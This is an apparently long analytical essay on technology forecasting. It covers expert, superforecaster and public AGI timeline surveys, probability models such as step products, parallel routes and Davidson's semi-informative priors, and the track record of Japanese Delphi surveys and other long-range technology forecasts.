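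In a June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

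It would be wrong to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050". If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which must happen after 2050. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians from separate questions and may come from different people.

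Panelists were also predicting whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed. This wording lets the institute settle the question later, but it requires panelists to guess other people's opinions. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already corrected a report that presented answers to a similarly worded question as plain probabilities. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

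The superforecasters' AGI date was three years earlier than the specialists', although Tichy's finding would suggest a later one, since superforecasters are generalists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that did fit Tichy's finding. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. So it is hard to say that AI specialists are consistently more optimistic than people who forecast for a hobby or a living.

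### What the public expects

Surveys of the public can show whether ordinary people expect nearly anything possible to arrive. In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,001 adults which of several developments would happen in the next 50 years:

| Development within 50 years | Share expecting it |
|---|---|
| Laboratories grow custom organs for people who need transplants | 81% |
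| Computers make art as good as people's | 51% |
| Scientists can teleport objects | 39% |
| People live in long-term colonies on other planets | 33% |
| People control the weather | 19% |

Most people did not expect everything on the list, so they weren't assuming that whatever is possible will happen. They were most confident about organs, at a time when doctors already did transplants and laboratories already grew tissue. Still, four in ten expected objects to be teleported, which nobody had a workable way to do. Physicists had teleported the quantum states of particles, and news reports of this may have made teleporting objects seem closer than it was.

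Americans are optimistic about medicine in particular. In 2010, 71% told Pew they expected a cure for cancer by 2050, and in 2016 about two-thirds expected a cure for most cancers within 50 years. Pew offered a single long period each time, so someone who expected a cure in five years gave the same answer as someone who expected to wait decades. The results show that most respondents expected a cure eventually, or at least within a lifetime, but they are little evidence of whether people expected one soon.

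The public's answers about AI seem to conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of its forecasts, according to Portfolio. For instance, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. This fits the finding that observers expect other people's projects to take longer.

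But US adults gave very early dates in the AIMS survey, in which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asks a nationally representative sample about AI and its moral status. In the 2023 wave, the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI with its own feelings and experiences, would arrive in five years.

The difference probably comes from what people had to estimate. They can estimate a share of working hours by starting from the offices and shops they know, whereas "sentient AI" is an idea from films and the news, and each person decides what would count. In the same wave, one in five adults said that some AI systems were *already* sentient. Those people were judging the chatbots they had seen, so they didn't need to infer what will happen from what is possible.

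## How much a proof of possibility should shift a forecast

A technology cannot arrive soon unless it is possible. If "soon" means within some fixed period, such as ten years, then

P(soon) = P(possible) × P(soon | possible)

The probability that a technology arrives within a given period is P(possible) times the probability that it arrives in that period if it is possible. A proof of possibility raises P(possible) to 1. If the proof gives no other information, the second probability stays the same, so the new forecast is the old one divided by the old value of P(possible).

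Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI is possible and gives it a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A proof that AGI is possible should multiply that forecast by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, raising it from 10% to 12.5%. For someone who started out 95% sure, the factor would be only about 1.05.

For most people who forecast AGI, a proof that it is possible should raise the forecast by about a quarter at most. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and anyone who believes that must be at least 80% sure that AGI is possible. A proof could therefore multiply their forecast for any date by at most 1.25. For example, a forecast of roughly 40% for AGI by 2050, based on the panel's answers, could rise to 50% at most.

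The more a forecaster doubts that a technology is possible, the more a proof should raise their forecast. In 1939 Fermi gave a chain reaction in uranium a 10% chance of being possible, so a proof could have multiplied his forecast by ten. But even a doubter's forecast cannot rise above P(soon | possible), the probability that the technology arrives soon if it is possible, and someone who has always thought it impossible may never have estimated that probability.

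Discoveries often do more than prove that something is possible. The discovery of fission also showed physicists which element to work with, so it raised the chance of success within a few years. A bird or a brain does little more than prove that flight or intelligence is possible, because engineers still have to find their own method. Forecasters can therefore ask how much of the remaining work a new piece of evidence removes.

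### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can estimate P(soon | possible) by listing everything that still has to happen and multiplying the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They agreed that AGI is possible, and thought it rather likely by 2100.

The forecast used a demanding definition of "transformative" AGI. The AGI had to do nearly all valuable work for no more than people charge, which they assumed was $25 an hour, with the cost of any robot bodies counted as part of the AGI's cost. Companies also had to be using it on a large scale already. A superhuman system that cost too much to run would not count. The forecast therefore covers three of the five stages: demonstration, delivery and diffusion.

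Each figure in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the right algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can acquire skills faster than people do | 40% |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 to compute | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
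| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% |
| An economic depression does not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and those of avoiding the five kinds of delay multiply to about 38%. So even without wars, pandemics or regulation, the forecast would be only about 1%.

The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most. To allow for large errors, they gave an 80% chance that AGI needs between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computation. But the estimates in HunterJay's essay start at 10^12 operations a second, and anyone who believes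 the low estimates will think this step is much easier.

Small changes in the individual figures have a large effect on the total:

- Ten steps at 58% each give about 0.4%.
- Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%.
- Ten steps at 90% each give about 35%.

Forecasters can't easily tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance for an event nobody has seen before, but that difference triples the forecast.

Forecasters also have some choice in how many steps to list. If a forecaster splits an 80% step in two, each half should get about 89%, so that the product stays the same. A forecaster who gives both halves 80% lowers the combined estimate for the two halves to 64% just by writing a longer list. Tversky and Kahneman's professionals made the opposite mistake when they judged a connected story and overestimated its probability.

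Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities will nearly always be small. They defend their method by saying that they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. This raised their estimates for chip factories and power stations, because they expected a world close to AGI to build them much faster. They also thought such a world would be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

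They may still not have adjusted enough. If AGI costs under $25 an hour to run, it probably needs fairly little computation, and so fewer chips. Assuming that cost should therefore make a forecaster noticeably more confident that there will be enough chips. The chance of a derailment also depends on when the technical steps succeed, since a war in 2041 cannot prevent something that spread through the economy in 2035.

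Since 2023, AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming, which makes the step about algorithms more likely. They learned partly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. That bears on the step about learning quickly, though a nurse's or a manager's work is harder to check. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen, and companies have spent far more on chips and data centres. No war over Taiwan has stopped chip production. If the risk of war is the same every year, getting through more than three of the twenty years without one raises the 70% chance of avoiding such a war to about 74%.

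None of this settles any of the steps, and the product of their probabilities can stay low even after generous revisions. Someone who now treated the first two steps as certain, gave the cost step a 50% chance and left the other probabilities unchanged would get about 5%. That is 13 times the original figure, but it is still a forecast that transformative AGI will probably not arrive by 2043.

### Counting the routes

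A list of steps is misleading if engineers can bypass some of them. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern Branwen argues that critics often find one part of a design that probably won't work and then dismiss the whole technology, although "to fail it must fail in all ways". Suppose a machine needs part C, which needs part B, which needs part A. A fault in A ruins that design, but engineers may find a substitute for A or build a different machine that does the same job.

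If five independent routes each have a 15% chance of working within some period, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 ≈ 56%

A critic could examine each route, correctly conclude that it will probably fail, and still be wrong about the technology.

Branwen's best example is the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of obtaining material for an atomic bomb at the same time. It needed alternatives in 1944, when its physicists found that plutonium from their reactors would go off too early in the planned gun-type bomb and turned to a design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives. Similarly, vacuum tubes could not keep shrinking, but computers kept improving because transistors replaced them.

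The 56% depends on the routes being independent, and real routes usually share some obstacles. Suppose all five need the same new material, which has a 50% chance of existing in time. If it does exist, each route has a 30% chance, so each still has a 15% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 42%

If all the routes need a material that people have only a 20% chance of getting, and each route would work 75% of the time with it, the chance that at least one works is about 20%. Each route's own chance is 15% in both cases. Adding more routes cannot raise the total above the chance of getting the material.

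Fusion companies are pursuing many reactor designs, for example, but most need materials that can survive years of neutron radiation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the routes to AGI also share a requirement. They expect any algorithm that works to run on transistor chips from very expensive factories, so every route would face the cost and supply steps in their table.

Branwen accepts that a critic may judge a technology infeasible from a single failure when physics rules out every route, or when every route passes through one very difficult step. He compares two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen variants. Repeated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and he thinks there is probably only one workable way to do that. Building the DNA from scratch can use any of several chemical methods. He therefore bet on building the DNA, although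 embryo selection had a considerable head start.

His argument supports "eventually" better than "soon". He recommends extrapolating a trend by twenty years and calls that, "in the grand scheme of things, a minor error of timing". Twenty years may be minor to someone asking whether a technology will ever exist, but it is the whole period that "soon" covers here. Pursuing several routes in parallel also costs money. The Manhattan Project had a wartime budget, whereas a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among five routes will lower each route's chance of success.

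### A chance of success each year

A forecaster who cannot list the steps or the routes can still use the number of years people have tried and failed. Nobody knows the yearly chance of inventing AGI, so a long run of failures is some evidence that it is low. In the die example, a run of failures gave no new information about the chance of rolling a 1 because everyone already knew it.

Tom Davidson (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned this idea into a forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A **prior** is the probability someone gives an event before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not yet built AGI, but nothing about what their systems can do. AGI here means software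 that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, that makes one success in 66 tries, so the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each try lasts. It becomes 99% if a try lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years.

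To avoid this, Davidson separately chose the **first-trial probability**, the chance assigned to success in the first year of serious effort. If this probability is 1/X, it is as if the record began with one success in X tries. Davidson calls that imaginary success a **virtual success**. After n real failures, the record has one success in X + n tries, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n).

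The chance of failing in each of the next m years is a product:

(X+n−1)/(X+n) × (X+n)/(X+n+1) × … × (X+n+m−2)/(X+n+m−1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (X+n−1)/(X+n+m−1). Subtracting that from 1 gives

chance of success in the next m years = m/(X+n+m−1)

With effort starting in 1956, and if nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the formula gives:

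- **X = 100:** 10 ÷ (100 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/179, or about 5.6%.
- **X = 300:** 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%.

With no failures, the ten-year figures would have been 9.2% and 3.2%. So seventy years of failure lower the forecast by about two-fifths for someone who started at 1/100, but by less than a fifth for someone who started at 1/300. The harder someone expected AGI to be at the start, the less its failure to arrive lowers their forecast.

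The number of virtual successes controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1/300 with half a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and only to 1/110 with ten. He thought the drop with ten was too small, because a century of failure should noticeably lower an estimate that began at 1/100.

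### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast depends mostly on X, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
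| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he found most informative, Davidson listed 11 advances in physics, medicine, transport, energy and other fields, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He reasoned that it would be odd to give a serious field almost no chance of reaching one of its central aims within a century.

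The list of 11 examples has a selection bias because it leaves out fields that tried and failed, or are still trying. With one virtual success, there is a 50% chance of success within the first X − 1 years, so a median of 75 years would suggest an X of about 76. If, for each success, another project had gone on for more than 75 years without succeeding, only a quarter of all the projects would have succeeded within 75 years, and X would be about 226. With two unfinished projects for each success, X would be about 376. Davidson tried to allow for this bias in his cautious estimate of 1/300, but nobody has counted the unfinished projects.

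The class of technologies under way in 2020 serves as a check on the prior. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing his work, points out that the same prior should apply to other goals, such as mind reading or a large extension of human life. If ten fields had each just started work on one such technology, and X were 100 for each, the expected number of successes in the first decade would be about 0.9. Davidson thought this was too high for transformative inventions and expected fewer than 0.5.

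He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, mistakenly gives that best guess as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

Possibility matters only a little in this method. It helps a technology qualify for the reference class, but so does a serious field trying to build it. Human cloning and wormholes are both possible as far as anyone knows, but neither has a comparable field working on it.

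### Leaving room for "impossible"

The formula assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson also considered a forecaster who initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Each year without AGI should raise that probability, because failure is more likely if AGI is impossible.

If AGI is possible, the chance of n failures in a row is (X−1)/(X+n−1). For X = 100 and 64 failures, this is 99/163, or about 61%. Bayes' rule then gives

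share for "impossible" = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 29%

For X = 300, the share rises only to 23%. For X = 10, it reaches 67%. Davidson found that figure implausible and took it as a reason to reject such a high first-trial probability.

After 70 failures, the share for X = 100 is about 30%, so the forecast for 2027 to 2036 is 0.7 × 5.6%, or about 3.9%. A proof that AGI is possible would restore it to 5.6%, multiplying it by about 1.43. The same proof in 1956 would have multiplied the forecast by 1.25, so seven decades of failure have slightly increased the effect of a proof.

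In his central estimate, Davidson gave an initial weight of only 10% to AGI being impossible. Most experts thought it feasible in principle, and he regarded the human brain as an existence proof.

### What Davidson concluded in 2021

Davidson's forecasts covered 2021 to 2036. He tried measuring progress in calendar years, researcher-years, and computation. In the last two versions, one trial was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far or in the computation that went into the largest AI system.

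| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The last two rows are higher because researchers and computation were increasing quickly, so the model counts a few years as many trials. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%.

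He concluded that past failure to build AGI is a poor reason for thinking it very unlikely in the near future. In his model, someone can put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% only if they believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson also combined the yearly chance with a list of independent achievements that he assumed AGI needs, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed. For X = 300, the forecast for 2036 then rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Early success is very unlikely when AGI needs many achievements, so more of the probability falls in later decades. The model also doesn't assume how many achievements remained in 2020, so there might have been only one.

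The result is very different if the forecaster knows that several unsolved steps remain. Under Laplace's generous rule, one step that has gone unsolved through 64 years of effort has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036 and a 61% chance by 2120. Three independent steps have only a 0.8% chance of all being solved by 2036, but a 22% chance by 2120. The two extra steps cut the chance by 2036 by a factor of about 25, but the chance by 2120 by a factor of less than three. This is how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can expect AGI this century and still give such a low probability for 2043.

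### Are the years equal trials?

The formula gives AGI its highest probability in the first year, when researchers had no useful computers and hardly any methods. It therefore implies that AGI was more likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson agreed that this is unrealistic, but replied that a forecaster can start counting later or use the version with several achievements, and that after a few decades the versions usually agree to within a factor of two.

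The starting date is also debatable. For X = 100, Davidson's forecast for 2036 is 8.9% if serious effort began in 1956. It rises to 12% with a start in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and falls to 3.3% with a start in 1650, when philosophers started trying to describe reasoning in symbols. Davidson thought years in the distant past should count for much less than recent ones because technological progress was much slower then, and this removes much of the effect of a very early start.

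One LessWrong reader rejected the whole approach in a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the site's copy of Epoch AI's guide. The reader argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, that it has no sensible probability, and that the resulting prior is "useless". Davidson's report contains a partial answer. Forecasters don't have to take the trials literally and can instead start from a judgement such as "a 25% chance within a hundred years of effort", which the formula then spreads over time. Davidson argued that other reasonable ways of spreading it would change the result by less than a factor of two. But the reader's doubt also applies to the 25%, because it is still a judgement.

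Treating years as trials also discards information, because a year in which researchers made a major advance and a year in which they made no progress each count as one failure. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence, including how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, and he acknowledged that some people consider it the most important evidence. He meant his figures as a starting point for someone who would then take that evidence into account.

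## What became of technologies that experts expected

Taking a list of past forecasts and counting how many came true is a fairer test than picking famous cases with hindsight. The largest such list comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed specialists about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, no other country has run such surveys without a break.

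### How the surveys work

The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method. According to *Foresight and Roadmapping Methodology*, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for military purposes in the 1950s. Committees of specialists first write short statements, called topics, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Each topic specifies one of four stages: scientific explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. The last three correspond roughly to demonstration, delivery and diffusion.

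Experts then rate how important each topic is and say when they expect it to come true. Some weeks later, they see the group's answers and reconsider their own. The published forecast is the median, the year by which half the experts expect the topic to come true.

The second round makes the experts agree more but not necessarily more accurate, since some simply move towards the majority. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the range of answers to the 2014 questionnaires narrowed for about half of the topics. The median date moved for only about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later.

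The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. The first five contain 4,320 topics, though some appear more than once. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth, and they have continued on a similar scale. The twelfth has about 836 topics and covers the period to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

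### About 70%, counting partial cases

In 2009, twelve panels of experts agreed on whether each topic from the first five surveys had been fully, partly or not realised. They found that about 70% had been realised at least in part. This share is the **realisation rate**.

Other groups had made similar assessments earlier, each about 20 years after the survey it covered. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, compares these assessments and examines why the results changed.

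| Survey published | Assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The combined rate for topics that came true fully or partly stays between 64% and 84%, but the share that came true in full fell from more than a quarter to a tenth. One reason is that the later surveys had fewer easy topics. In the first survey, 24.2% of topics had dates in the near future, compared with 1.7% in the fifth. The share of topics about widespread use also rose, from 19% to 27%. Assessors find these hard to judge because nobody has defined how widespread the use must be, so they often choose "partly".

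These reasons don't explain the whole table. The second survey had even more short-range topics than the first (31.7%), yet fewer of them came true in full and far more in part. The 1994 assessors probably drew the line between "fully" and "partly" differently from the 1989 assessors.

In a newer check, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), the Institute for Future Engineering assessed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and found that about 70% had come true at least in part, almost the same total as in the earlier check. Its researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they couldn't settle to a network of specialists, and had experts in each field review the results. The 147 topics from the fifth survey were all ones that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised, so the overall share is slightly lower than it would have been if the sample had included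 that survey's realised topics.

The 70% figure covers only topics that a committee thought worth asking about within a thirty-year horizon, which is a much stronger condition than breaking no law of nature. It is therefore not the chance that a possible technology arrives. Even among these selected topics, roughly three in ten had not come true in any form. Yokoo found that more topics came true in full as the years went by, but that the unrealised group did not shrink. Some of the unrealised topics had become pointless, and others may need many more decades. The rate could not have reached 100%, because the committees sometimes listed rival technologies that could not all succeed.

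The figure is also a very poor measure of timing. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say in which year something came true. A topic expected in 1980 that arrived in 2008 therefore counts as a complete success. Some topics were not yet due when the panels met, and those count as failures unless they came early.

### Which fields did well, and what stopped the rest

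Topics in health, medicine, life science, safety and the environment had high realisation rates when partly realised topics were counted. Information and communication technology had the highest rate of full realisation, a stricter measure. Energy and transport did badly. Topics were generally more likely to come true if experts expected them early and less likely if experts considered them unimportant, though there were some exceptions in computing.

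Several of the successes in computing describe things people now do online. In 1971 respondents expected a worldwide real-time system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected people to search and browse electronic libraries of text, pictures and film by 2005. These topics describe fairly well what people wanted from the internet, though none of them mentions it.

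For each topic that had not come true, the 2009 panels gave a reason. The table shows some examples.

| Topic | Expected | Reason given in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine against HIV | 2003 | Technical difficulty |
| Room-temperature superconductors widely used in industry | 2008 | Technical difficulty |
| Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 | Social problem |
| Profitable mining of the deep-sea bed | 2006 | Cost |
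| A worldwide ISDN (digital telephone) network | 2004 | Another technology replaced it |
| Electronic newspapers sent by broadcast signal | 2001 | Little need |

Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall that expected technologies were not realised, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. In energy, transport, construction, space and the deep sea, cost mattered about as much, and sometimes more. In communications, alternatives had taken the place of about 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys.

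Industrial products using room-temperature superconductors were further away than the forecast date suggests. As far as anyone knew, a material that superconducts at room temperature was physically possible, but in both 1992 and 2009 nobody knew of one or how to find one. Engineers can't use a material before someone has found it, and experience with factories doesn't help a respondent predict when that will happen.

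The last two rows are a different kind of failure, because people got what they wanted by other means. Data crosses borders over the internet instead of ISDN, and newspapers are on the web. Similarly, every survey from 1987 to 2005 had a topic on large solar panels of *amorphous* silicon that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. Those panels never came, but ordinary crystalline silicon panels now pass 20%. This is Branwen's point about counting the routes, and it means a count of unrealised topics somewhat understates how often people got the capability they wanted.

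### Preventing the spread of cancer

Most cancer deaths result from metastasis, the spread of the disease to other organs. Topics on preventing metastasis recurred across the surveys. The table combines dates from Yokoo's article with one from NISTEP's *第７回技術予測調査（抜粋）* (2001), an extract from the seventh survey. Where the table gives two dates for one survey before 2010, one comes from specialists in medicine and the other from specialists in life science.

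| Survey | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| 2010 | 2023 for a drug, 2032 for general use | 13 and 22 |

Over 33 years, the expected date slipped by at least 30 years. The five or six forecasts made in that time all failed for the same reason, so they are closer to one failure. If the yearly chance of success had been constant, and even odds within 16 years, there would still have been a 25% chance of no success in the 32 years from 1977 to 2009. Yokoo also picked the topic because its date kept slipping.

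The third column is harder to excuse. After 1993 passed, respondents had evidence that the problem was more difficult than their predecessors had thought, so one would expect the estimated wait to grow, but it stayed at around 16 years. They may have thought that what biologists had since learned about cancer made up for the added difficulty. Or "fifteen to twenty years" may simply be what specialists say about a problem that looks solvable but that nobody knows how to solve, much as fusion researchers did.

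The forecast date for traffic control in large cities slipped in a similar way. The first survey's respondents expected a system that would keep traffic flowing smoothly in the biggest cities by 1983, and those of 1977 expected it by 1996. By 1992 the expected date was 2003. Later committees changed the topic, first to managing demand for road space and then to separate measures such as working from home, so nobody can say whether the original forecast came true.

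### The topics that came early

Some technologies arrived early. When assessors reviewed each survey some twenty years later, about 20 to 30% of the topics not yet due had already been at least partly realised. This was especially common in life science. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with dates after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two came early.

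Yokoo lists 13 topics from that survey that came true more than five years ahead of time, nine of them in life science or medicine. Every one of the 13 is only *partly* realised, and some of the judgements are very generous:

- Researchers would explain the mechanism of ageing and apply it in anti-ageing therapy (expected 2018).
- Developers would produce AI that imitates the brain's thought process (expected 2017).
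- Space tourism around the Earth would become available (expected 2016).

By 2009 a few very rich people had paid for a trip to the International Space Station, so the third judgement is defensible. The other two are hard to accept. In 2009 neural networks were still a minority interest, and people disagree even now about whether AI systems think as brains do. But the topic set no standard for how close the imitation had to be, and under the panels' rules a topic was partly realised if one could reasonably interpret it as having come true. Vague topics about large scientific questions benefit most from this rule, and life science has many of them, so some of the field's good record probably comes from how its topics are worded.

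In 1971, the experts' median date for cloning laboratory animals from ordinary body cells was 2000. Dolly the sheep was announced three years earlier, in February 1997. Yet respondents to the sixth survey, who completed it just before the announcement, put the practical use of such cloning in livestock at 2015. Practical use comes later than a first success, which explains part of the gap, but little in their answers suggests that they expected a breakthrough within weeks.

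Yokoo thinks this shows a weakness of the Delphi method, because if a few researchers know that a result is close, the median hides their view. In the article's original Japanese version, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo adds that the date of 2000 meant roughly that half of the experts in 1971 thought cloning could be done in the long run, and was not really a prediction of the year.

### Technologies missing from the list

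A realisation rate covers only the technologies included in a survey, and the committees that choose them follow fashion. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the fourth to twelfth surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then fewer each time until there were none in 2010. The number then rose to 6, then 29, then 44 in the newest survey.

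Committees in the 1980s and 1990s wrote survey topics about a workstation that would stand in for a secretary and a chip that would understand emotions. The emotion chip appeared in three consecutive surveys, and respondents rated it less important each time. By 2010 the committees had dropped AI from their topics, at least by that name. Within a few years neural networks were transforming the field, and even accurate forecasts on every 2010 topic would not have warned anyone of that change.

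### Results from Britain and the United States

Japan's 70% looks much better than the British result. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked the estimates experts gave in Britain's Delphi survey of the 1990s. The experts had expected about two-thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006.

That is a poor result for anyone who took the dates literally, but it wasn't fair to expect the full two-thirds. If the experts' median dates had been perfectly judged, each statement due by 2004 would have had at least an even chance of coming true by then, so a good score would have been about a third of all the statements, or somewhat more. The British check also came little more than a decade after the survey, while the Japanese panels waited at least 17 years and gave credit for partial success.

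The American engineer Richard Albright reviewed predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. According to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), he found that about 80% of the predictions about computing and communications were correct, but less than about 50% were correct in every other field.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, did something similar for weapons. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built a complete system and shown in tests that it worked, had put one on sale, or had fielded one even as an experiment, whether or not any army used it widely.

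The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for guns, missiles, armour and vehicles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti also calculated a success rate of 89% by counting as a success every forecast that pointed to an active and promising line of research. That test is far too easy, since fusion would have passed it at any time since the 1950s.

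Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to judge, which probably raised the 0.76 average. They also turned cautious statements ("if research succeeds, X may be available") into flat ones, which probably lowered it. The list also contains near-opposites. One writer said that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted one on a flying gunship, so one of the two was bound to be right. Kott and Perconti worry most that they did not count the important technologies that all five writers missed.

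They compare their score with one other long-range test. In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not strong.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) reports the lowest success rates. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The margin on either side was 30% of the forecast's length, or three years for a ten-year forecast and six for a twenty-year one. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, while longer ones succeeded only 14% of the time despite their wider margins.

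Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about dates, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at all. Events were also as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, which doesn't fit well with Tichy's view that experts lean towards optimism.

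### Why the success rates differ so much

The rates run from 14% to about 80%, and most of that spread could come from the rules for scoring.

| Record | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, first five surveys | Exists at least in part when a panel checks, whatever the predicted year | About 70% |
| Brandes | Realised by 2006 | A fraction, against two-thirds expected by 2004 |
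| Albright | Correct for 2000 | About 80% in computing and communications, under about 50% elsewhere |
| Kott and Perconti | A tested system exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues, over ten years ahead | Happens within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |

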